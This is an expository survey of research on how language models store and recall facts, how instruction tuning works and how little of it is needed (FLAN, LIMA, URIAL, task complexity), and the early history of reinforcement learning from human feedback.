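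Hiding names in the training text cut the closed-book LAMA score of a model with 1.7 billion weights from 34.7% to 3.9%. The effect grew with the share of names hidden. The average over two closed-book tests was 34.1% with no names hidden, 20.9% with half hidden, 9.0% with three quarters hidden, and 2.9% when every name the program could find was hidden. General language ability did not fall on SuperGLUE, where a model trained on anonymised text averaged 65.8, compared with 64.4 for the matching model trained on ordinary text. When given a passage containing the answer, the models trained on anonymised text usually did better than the ordinary ones.

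The researchers' usual procedure also hid the names in the test questions, which could have caused part of the collapse, since a model can't recall the birthplace of someone identified only as PERSON184. However, Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9% for questions with the names left in, though they don't discuss that figure. An ordinary model that continued its training on anonymised text still scored 28.5%. If its test questions also hid the names, then hidden names alone don't explain a drop to 3%. The experiment was small, with at most 20 billion training tokens, but the steady decline is what one would expect if models store mainly what they have to predict.

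### Feed-forward layers as memories

In each transformer layer, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of GPT-3's weights. Ignoring some constants, such a network computes

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

where x is the token's vector and every k and v is a list of learned weights. The product x · k is large when x resembles k, and the function f turns negative products into zero or nearly zero. The network therefore compares x with each "key" k and adds the matching "value" v in proportion to how well they match. GPT-3 has 49,152 such pairs in each of its 96 layers, or about 4.7 million in total.

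In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that these layers store pairs of keys and values, where each key detects a pattern in the text and its value favours the tokens likely to come next. They looked up the training passages that activated each key most strongly, and found that keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word and keys in the upper layers to a subject, such as television shows. For up to 3.5% of keys in the upper layers, the token that the value favoured most was the actual next token in the passage that activated the key most strongly. This rate is low but thousands of times higher than chance, and the model combines many values to make a prediction. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing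 these pairs with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to separate a model's activity into readable parts.

A fact such as a building's location could be stored in one such pair or spread across thousands. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to find which parts of the network matter most for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saved all the vectors inside the network. Next they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Finally they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved vector each time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. It recovered most when they restored vectors in either of two places. One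 was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes out there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where the feed-forward networks contributed much more than attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced information from the subject to the answer by blocking attention between chosen tokens in chosen layers. In their account of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add many facts about the company to the vector at "Music", including facts irrelevant to the prompt. Attention carries the relation, "owned by", to the last token. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token then use the relation to extract the matching fact from the "Music" vector,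 which makes "Apple" probable. Many of these heads also had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the feed-forward networks are not the only place where facts are stored.

### Editing a fact, and what an edit proves

To confirm what they had found, Meng and colleagues tried to change individual facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one feed-forward network as a memory that turns an input k into an output v. For example, suppose the model places the Louvre in France and the researchers want it to answer "England". They record the input k* that reaches W at the last token of "the Louvre", then search for an output v* that would make the model predict "England". The simplest change to W that produces v* is

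W′ = W + (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For other inputs, the output changes in proportion to how closely the input resembles k*, so an input at right angles to k* gives the same output as before. ROME also uses statistics from a large body of text to limit the effect on other subjects.

A good edit should hold when someone rewords the question and should not change answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, installed every new fact, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects. ROME did well on both counts. Its edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, the same place causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that the facts are stored there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024),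 Sharma, Atkinson and Bau found a similar pattern in Mamba, a language model with no attention.

A successful edit shows that a change at one place is enough to change the answer, but the original fact may have come from somewhere else, because an edit at any step between question and answer can override it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared causal tracing and editing fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in the layers where it shows the strongest effect for that fact. They found almost no such relation. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing result for a particular fact did almost nothing to help predict whether the edit would succeed, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little.

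An inserted fact may also differ from a learned one. ROME's change has a mathematical form simple enough to reveal which layer was edited, according to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025). Restoring vectors in the middle layers brings back the right answer, which is good evidence that those layers take part in recall. The evidence that a particular matrix contains a particular fact is much weaker.

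### When a stored fact becomes usable

A model can memorise a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. Wang and colleagues gave BART extra training on 547 Wikipedia passages, after which it could restore 66.3% of the answers they had blanked out of those passages. It still failed most questions about the same passages, even after practice on other questions about them. (With 6,020 passages, it could restore only 3.9% of the blanks.)

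In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers that began in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied when a model can use the facts it has stored to answer questions. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained models from scratch on biographies of all these people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of them and tested the models on the other half. Because the biographies were invented, they knew exactly what each model had read and how often.

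Models trained on one biography per person learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to about 97%. Repeating the same biography more often did not have this effect.

The training loss explains why. Suppose every copy of a biography gives the birth date, then the city, the university and the employer. To predict the employer, the model can use the name and all the details in between, and training may tie the employer to that whole combination, but a question such as "Who does Anya Forger work for?" contains only the name. When the order varies, the name is the one cue that always comes before the employer, so the model learns to link the two directly. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training small classifiers on the models' internal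 vectors. They could read a person's attributes from the vector at the name in models trained on varied biographies, but mostly not in models trained on a single biography per person.

Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped. When the training data had one biography per person and questions about half of the people mixed in from the start, the models answered about 87% of questions about the other half. Varied biographies of some people also improved recall for people who had only one. The web is similar for well-known facts, since many people describe them in their own words and many pages list questions with answers. This may be why GPT-3 could answer trivia questions without fine-tuning.

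### How much a model can store

In a 2024 paper from the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per weight. A fact's size in bits depends on how many alternatives it rules out. One birth city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the attributes of one invented person take about 48 bits. Across many model sizes, they found a limit of about 2 bits per weight, so storing one person's attributes takes the capacity of about 24 weights. To reach this limit, the models had to see each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

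The rest of the training data also affected how much the models stored. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored up to 20 times less about the people when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk. Adding a website's name to the start of each useful document recovered much of the loss, because the models could learn which source was worth memorising.

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so only memorisation can lower the loss. Their estimate is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure of 2 bits because reproducing a random string is a different task from learning the attributes that belong to a name. On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity,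 then relied increasingly on patterns shared by many passages.

These limits are small compared with the training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 1.5 trillion bits, but it trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is at most a tenth of a bit per token, while Shannon's lowest estimate of the information in English was 0.6 bits per letter. Even the largest models therefore have to leave out most details of their training text, and storing the details that recur most often lowers the loss most.

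### Rare facts and reversed questions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched pretraining data for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. Newer models also do worse on rare facts, but to a smaller degree. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of a sample of Wikipedia pages. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact within its original passage, then asked separate questions about the facts it could supply. Gemini 3 Pro, answering without intermediate reasoning, recalled 84.6% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. It could supply 94.5% of the rare facts in their original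 passages, so most of its failures on them were failures to recall facts it had stored.

The other standard failure occurs when a question reverses the order in which the model learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". Given the name, the models could complete the statement. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they almost never gave the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. The same asymmetry appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity child of a given parent only 33% of the time.

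The two directions carry the same information to anyone who understands the statement, but they are different prediction problems. Training on the sentence makes "Abyssal Melodies" more probable after "Uriah Hawthorne". The model never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. The account of recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues also gives reason to expect the reverse question to fail, since the layers that add facts to the vector for "Hawthorne" aren't used that way when the question contains only the title. Meng and colleagues found that edits also work in only one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. However, models can usually reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

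The gap is smaller for facts that the web states in both orders. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversing them made them no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could therefore recognise many answers to reversed questions that they failed to produce, which suggests that the link exists in the weights but a reversed question often fails to activate it.

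## Instruction tuning, and how much of it is needed

A base model answers questions reliably only when given a suitable prompt. Instruction tuning changes the weights so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a plainly worded request. The procedure differs little from pretraining, and much of its effect appears after very few examples. Some researchers take the small number of examples needed as evidence that the base model already had the abilities.

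### How instruction tuning works

Training on pairs of instructions and responses takes three steps.

1. A program writes each pair into a chat template, a fixed layout that shows where each turn begins and ends. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, used a layout with a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a special token for the end.
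2. The model predicts each token of the sequence, as in pretraining, but the program computes the loss on the response tokens only.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

If x is the instruction with its markers and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the loss for one pair is

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Princeton NLP's *Large Language Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides, lists only two differences between instruction tuning and pretraining: people or programs have selected the data, and the instruction doesn't count towards the loss. The usual reason for leaving the instruction out is that the user will always supply it, so the model doesn't need to learn to write one. However, Shi and colleagues (2024), whom Hewitt and colleagues cite, got better results by counting both the instruction and the response.

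The wording of the markers seems to matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with the letters A and B and reached the same conclusions. The end token is useful because nothing in particular makes a base model stop after one answer. When someone types a message to a tuned model, the chat program puts the message in the template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the end token.

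As a made-up example, suppose a base model is given the instruction "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". It might assign a probability of 0.6 to starting another request, such as one for a cake recipe, and only 0.05 to starting the tiramisu recipe. The loss on the first token of the response is then 3.0 nats. Once the recipe has begun, the base model may already assign most of the following tokens a probability of 0.8 or more, for a loss of at most about 0.2 nats each. In this example, instruction tuning therefore makes its largest corrections on the first few tokens, where the model either starts an answer or starts something else.

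*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) shows how the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 answered a word problem about a customer who buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base version wrote the heading "Solution", added the three prices to get $203, and continued with headings for an explanation and hints, much like an online worksheet. The chat version, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked out the cost of each item in a numbered list and gave the correct total of $694. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models may also repeat the question or add background information without answering.

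This stage takes far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites OpenAI's figures for its InstructGPT models, where supervised tuning of the largest took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Tuning therefore added about 0.13% to the computation, though this leaves out the cost of paying people to write the responses.

### Public datasets rewritten as instructions

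The first instruction data came from existing datasets. Researchers had spent years collecting labelled examples for separate tasks, often by giving crowd workers written guidelines. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) turned such guidelines into instructions for a model. Their collection, Natural Instructions, covered 61 narrow tasks from nine datasets, such as writing a question about a passage or writing a wrong answer to a question. They claimed to be the first to show that instructions help a model with tasks it was not trained on.

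Later that year, Google researchers applied the idea to a much larger model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on 62 public datasets and named the result FLAN. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. For film reviews labelled by sentiment, one template might ask whether a review is positive, while another might reverse the task and ask the model to write a positive review.

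To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each test, leaving out the whole cluster under test. One cluster was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model for that test was trained on translation, summarisation, sentiment and other tasks, but on no inference datasets. The researchers also left out paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. This is stricter than leaving out only the dataset under test, since a model could learn inference from one dataset and apply it to another.

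Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the prompt wording that had worked best for each dataset on separate development data. It still beat GPT-3 on 10 of them when only GPT-3 was given examples. Tuning also improved most scores over FLAN's own base model, which is a more direct comparison because GPT-3 also differed from FLAN in size and training data. However, tuning helped on only three of the seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that were written as unfinished sentences. A base model already completes unfinished sentences, so an instruction adds little.

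Wei and colleagues also trained a model without the instructions. In a translation example, it saw only "The dog runs." and its French equivalent. It did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks, as did a model whose inputs began with the name of the task and dataset. Training on many tasks therefore did not explain the gain by itself. Adding more task clusters did help, and average scores on held-out clusters were still rising when the researchers had used all seven available for that test.

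The benefit also depended on model size. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights, but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks took up a small model's capacity, leaving less for new tasks. If this is right, the size at which tuning starts to help must vary with the model and the data, because T0, a model with 11 billion weights, gained a great deal from similar training the same year.

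*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, a tuned version of Google's T5. The team invited researchers to write prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed 2,073 of them for 177 datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task left out of its tuning, although it was about 16 times smaller. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the typical score and made the results depend less on how the test question was phrased.

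The GPT-2 paper claimed that prediction teaches tasks implicitly. Sanh and colleagues discussed this claim in the T0 paper and suspected that much of what base models can do without examples comes from explicit demonstrations on the web, such as lists of trivia questions with answers. On this view, instruction tuning continues what pretraining began, with a much higher concentration of demonstrations.

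### Larger mixtures and model-written data

Google then extended FLAN's approach to over 1,800 tasks and tuned PaLM on them to produce Flan-PaLM (2022). However, datasets rewritten as instructions consist mostly of tasks researchers like to test, such as classification and short answers, while people who use an assistant ask for emails, plans and explanations. OpenAI found that on its own users' requests, GPT-3 tuned on public instruction datasets did worse than GPT-3 tuned on responses that OpenAI's labelers had written.

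Writing good responses by hand takes a lot of time, so Self-Instruct (2022) used a model to do most of the writing. Wang and other researchers gave GPT-3 a few human-written instructions as examples, then had it write new instructions and responses to them. A filter removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones. Researchers at Stanford used a variant of the method with a newer OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples, and tuned a small Meta model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions better than most people at the time expected from such a cheap procedure.

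A small dataset suited to the task may work better for tuning than a much larger one that is not. In experiments by Dettmers and colleagues, summarised by Türkoğlu, a model tuned on 9,000 conversations did better on chatbot tests than one tuned on 450,000 examples from the FLAN collection. The models did not rank in the same order on knowledge tests, so which dataset was better depended on the ability being tested.

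Recent open recipes combine all these sources. The Allen Institute for AI published Tulu 3 in late 2024, with a training mixture of roughly 940,000 examples. The mixture includes public datasets and prompts that language models wrote to teach particular skills, such as mathematics, coding and following exact constraints on the output. Stronger models wrote many of the responses. The institute trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3, its 2025 model family, on long worked solutions that other reasoning models had generated. In both recipes, developers choose the skills first, collect or generate examples for each, and remove examples that overlap with the tests.

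### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Alpaca's 52,000 examples were already few compared with FLAN's. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how much smaller the number could be. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", where "alignment" means training a base model to act as an assistant. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

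"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes tuning a 65-billion-weight Meta model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 200 of the examples themselves. They took the rest from existing sources, with 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from a later version of Natural Instructions. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens.

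Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA or saw no difference in 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 58% of those with Google's Bard and 65% of those with an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA's first version often lost track in longer conversations, failing on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught the model to hold a conversation, so that ability very probably came from pretraining.

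Tuning a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not noticeably change ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness. Selecting better-written answers raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's evidence has two weaknesses. Most of the test prompts asked for advice, explanations or creative writing, where a pleasant and well-organised answer can win even if some details are wrong. And GPT-4's responses still won outright 57% of the time, so the result shows that 1,000 examples achieve a lot, but not that they are enough.

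### Counting the tokens that change

To compare base and tuned models, Lin and colleagues had the tuned model write a response. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. In their main comparison, between Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

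The remaining tokens, between 5 and 8% depending on the pair of models, were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model would have chosen the same tokens for the facts, including "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank later on, consistent with the tiramisu example.

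These percentages probably make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. The base model always received the tuned model's response up to that point, so it never had to recover from a bad start. If it had written the first token itself, it might have produced a second question, and the later tokens would not have matched. A single changed token, such as a digit in a sum, can also decide whether an answer is right. The experiment does show that a base model can continue a good answer that has already been started.

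A prompt can supply that beginning. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three example questions with polished answers. They put it before every question and did not change the model's weights. GPT-4 rated ordinary responses from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to harmful requests. With URIAL, the average for the base version of Llama 2 70B rose from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's own chat version. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 in its tuned version. The smaller Llama 2 7B rose from 2.90 to 4.33 but stayed below its chat version, which scored 4.47.

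URIAL therefore works best with a strong base model. Even then, the open models remained weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues wrote that these tasks may still require tuning.

### Following instructions without seeing any

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from LIMA's data and tuned models on the responses alone, so the training contained no information about which response belonged to which instruction. Even so, a judge model picked the response-tuned Llama 2 7B over the ordinary instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model won only 2.4% of the time against the instruction-tuned version.

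To explain this, they tested whether the base model already matched instructions with responses, by checking whether it gave the right response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model gives a good recipe a probability of one in a billion and an essay on tax law one in a trillion. The recipe ranks above the essay, but the model is far more likely to continue with another request than with either. If training makes everything that looks like an assistant's response more probable, both the recipe and the essay become more probable, and the recipe remains much more probable than the essay.

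Even that much may not be needed. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on requests for a poem with a given title, each paired with the poem. The model then wrote ordinary recipes and biographies when asked, and won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The win rate was 23.7% after training on mathematics problems, but only 2.1% after training on chess games. That was no better than the base model, so not every kind of fine-tuning has this effect.

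Finally, they left the weights unchanged and wrote three rules by hand. The rules made the end token gradually more probable as a response grew longer, penalised repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. They multiplied the model's probabilities by those from the rules, then rescaled the products to sum to one. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no information about cooking or history, so they can hardly have created the ability to answer questions on these subjects.

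The FLAN experiment, where removing the instructions did a lot of harm, measured something different, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result. FLAN was tested on unfamiliar tasks with exact answers, and a model that misread the instruction got no credit. In the later experiments, the judge compared open-ended responses, and the base models were newer. A win rate near 24% is also far below parity. Hewitt and colleagues show that it takes very little to make a model start answering, which doesn't mean it takes as little to make it answer well.

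### What additional examples improve

When a test has right answers, performance keeps rising with more data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, usually from 100 up to several thousand. They tested them on mathematics, coding, following precise instructions and questions that require several facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

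P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26, for instance from 40% to 50%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so such a curve must flatten eventually.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error, which showed what was improving. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more examples.

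Another experiment points to a problem with the evidence for LIMA. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. GPT-4o, following the instructions given to LIMA's judges, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently rewarded the conversational style and ignored whether the answer was correct. On questions that combine several facts, it did prefer the more accurate model, but only 57% of the time.

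LIMA's flat curve therefore shows ratings of helpfulness, while the rising curves show correct answers. The rising curves are good evidence that tuning changes more than tone. They are weaker evidence that it creates reasoning ability, because a model might already have been able to solve the problems and become more reliable at it. The solved problems also showed the model a useful method, splitting each problem into smaller questions. Models that started out better at a task stayed ahead throughout tuning, and larger models gained more from extra data. Pretraining thus affected both where a model started and how much it could learn from each example.

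### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate style from substance inside the network. A transformer produces a vector h for the current position, and its last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. They left all the earlier layers of the Llama 2 base model unchanged and trained only an addition to the last one,

scores = (W + ΔW) h

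so that the resulting probabilities would match those of the chat version as closely as possible. The modified model can choose different words for the same internal vector. It can't combine information from earlier tokens in any new way. They called whatever this method could reproduce "superficial knowledge". These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, and of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

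| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 3.7 | 34 |
| Llama 2 7B, new output layer | 14.0 | 66 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 23.0 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6 | 23 |
| Llama 2 13B, new output layer | 22.6 | 55 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 32.4 | 71 |

Chen and colleagues report that the new output layer recovered, on average, 58% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the gain on tests of harmful and toxic output. By comparison, the smaller model scored only 5.8% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's examples and 4.9% with the URIAL prompt.

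The pastry problem shows what the new output layer didn't fix. With it, the base model began "To find the total cost" like the chat version, and correctly calculated that the three items cost $204, $160 and $330. It then added them up to $894 instead of $694. The base model's most likely token for the hundreds digit was 8, whereas the chat version had learned to put a 6 there. The better layout led the model to multiply before adding, but the final addition needed a calculation that the earlier layers didn't perform correctly.

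The gap can't all be credited to instruction tuning, because the chat version was also trained with reinforcement learning. The definition of "superficial" is also questionable. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, so a change to it is very large, even if the layer's position may make the change shallow. A change deeper in the network could be much smaller.

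### Measuring the change in bits

The disagreement so far is partly about words. LIMA counts examples, URIAL changes a prompt, and the output-layer experiment limits where the weights may change. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a single scale for all of these. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights for free. In symbols, the task complexity is

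C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

Without a pretrained model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would have to be very long. If a short program is enough once it can use the pretrained weights, most of the needed information must already be in the weights. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that pretrained weights make short programs sufficient for many difficult tasks.

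A program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples together with the code to train on them, or a list of changes to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model itself to compress the prompts and training examples. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Predictable text therefore adds little to the program's length, which comes mostly from text the model predicts poorly.

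Some of the programs that worked were very short. The three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and SmolLM3, initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. The shortest useful programs were prompts. Training on a few examples did better at medium lengths, and changing the weights directly did best at the greatest lengths.

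Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. From the pretrained checkpoint, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). Pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the best program amounted to a new set of weights. For the post-trained checkpoints of both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) scored little better. Post-training had cut the length needed for the best score by a factor of hundreds for Olmo 3 7B and millions for SmolLM3.

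| Model and task | Best score from pretrained checkpoint | Program length needed, pretrained | Program length needed, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 MB | About 1 KB |
| Olmo 3 7B, precise instructions (IFEval) | 68.5% | 3.1 MB | About 1 KB |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 GB | About 1 KB |

Given these numbers, both sides can be partly right. A few hundred bytes can be enough for a good score, which fits LIMA and URIAL, but the best possible score can take megabytes or more, consistent with the rising curves of Raghavendra and colleagues. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score, so needing a lot of information for the last few points doesn't refute the hypothesis. They also tested the output-layer method of Chen and colleagues and found that its programs were neither short nor especially accurate.

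Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every reported length is an upper bound, and a better prompt might achieve the same result with a shorter program. The length also excludes the data and computation used to find the program, so a short program may still be very hard to find. The post-trained checkpoints had also gone through more than instruction tuning, and their training data included practice problems for both GSM8K and IFEval. This could explain part of the drop in program length and part of the rise in SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers ran two further tasks, on translation and inference, to separate the effects.

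### Instruction text in the pretraining data

All these comparisons assume that a base model has had no instruction tuning, and this is less and less true. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly including instruction data in pretraining. Some of this data gets in by accident, since the web now contains many conversations with chatbots. Even FLAN's base model had trained on dialogues as well as web pages and Wikipedia.

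If a base model's training data already included thousands of requests followed by polished answers, then 1,000 further examples or a three-example prompt may only elicit a format it has already learned. The experiments would then overstate how much a model can learn from ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their main tests on an early 2024 version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. Tuned on responses alone, it won 43.7% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, nearly the same share as Llama 2. This is the best available evidence that their result doesn't depend on hidden instruction data, although the web pages in OLMo's training data must have contained some.

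In newer models, pretraining and instruction tuning differ mainly in their data, because the same loss applies to an instruction and its answer in either stage. If a developer moves a million worked solutions from the tuning set to the pretraining set, the "base" model will need less tuning, but the finished model will have learned from the same data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues limited this problem in most of their experiments by using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. Researchers who have only a company's released weights usually can't do the same, since few companies publish intermediate checkpoints or training data.

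## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate existing responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes the responses itself, people compare them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and then to build ChatGPT.

### Why judge whole answers

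In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued for training on people's judgements, partly because next-token training does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym. If the reference summary of an email is "The flight leaves at nine", next-token training penalises a model for preferring "departs" to "leaves" in the same way as for preferring "ten" to "nine", although only the wrong hour would make someone miss the plane. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

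Someone who reads a whole answer can take both problems into account, and choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. But a judgement contains much less detail than a written response, and it comes after the last token without showing which tokens helped or hurt. Reinforcement learning methods are designed to learn from this kind of feedback. A program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-reward attempts more likely.

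### From backflips to summaries

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the program that controlled the robot or played the game. People judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour. About an hour of their time was enough to teach complex behaviours such as a backflip, which is hard to define in a hand-written reward formula. Collecting new comparisons during training kept the program from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

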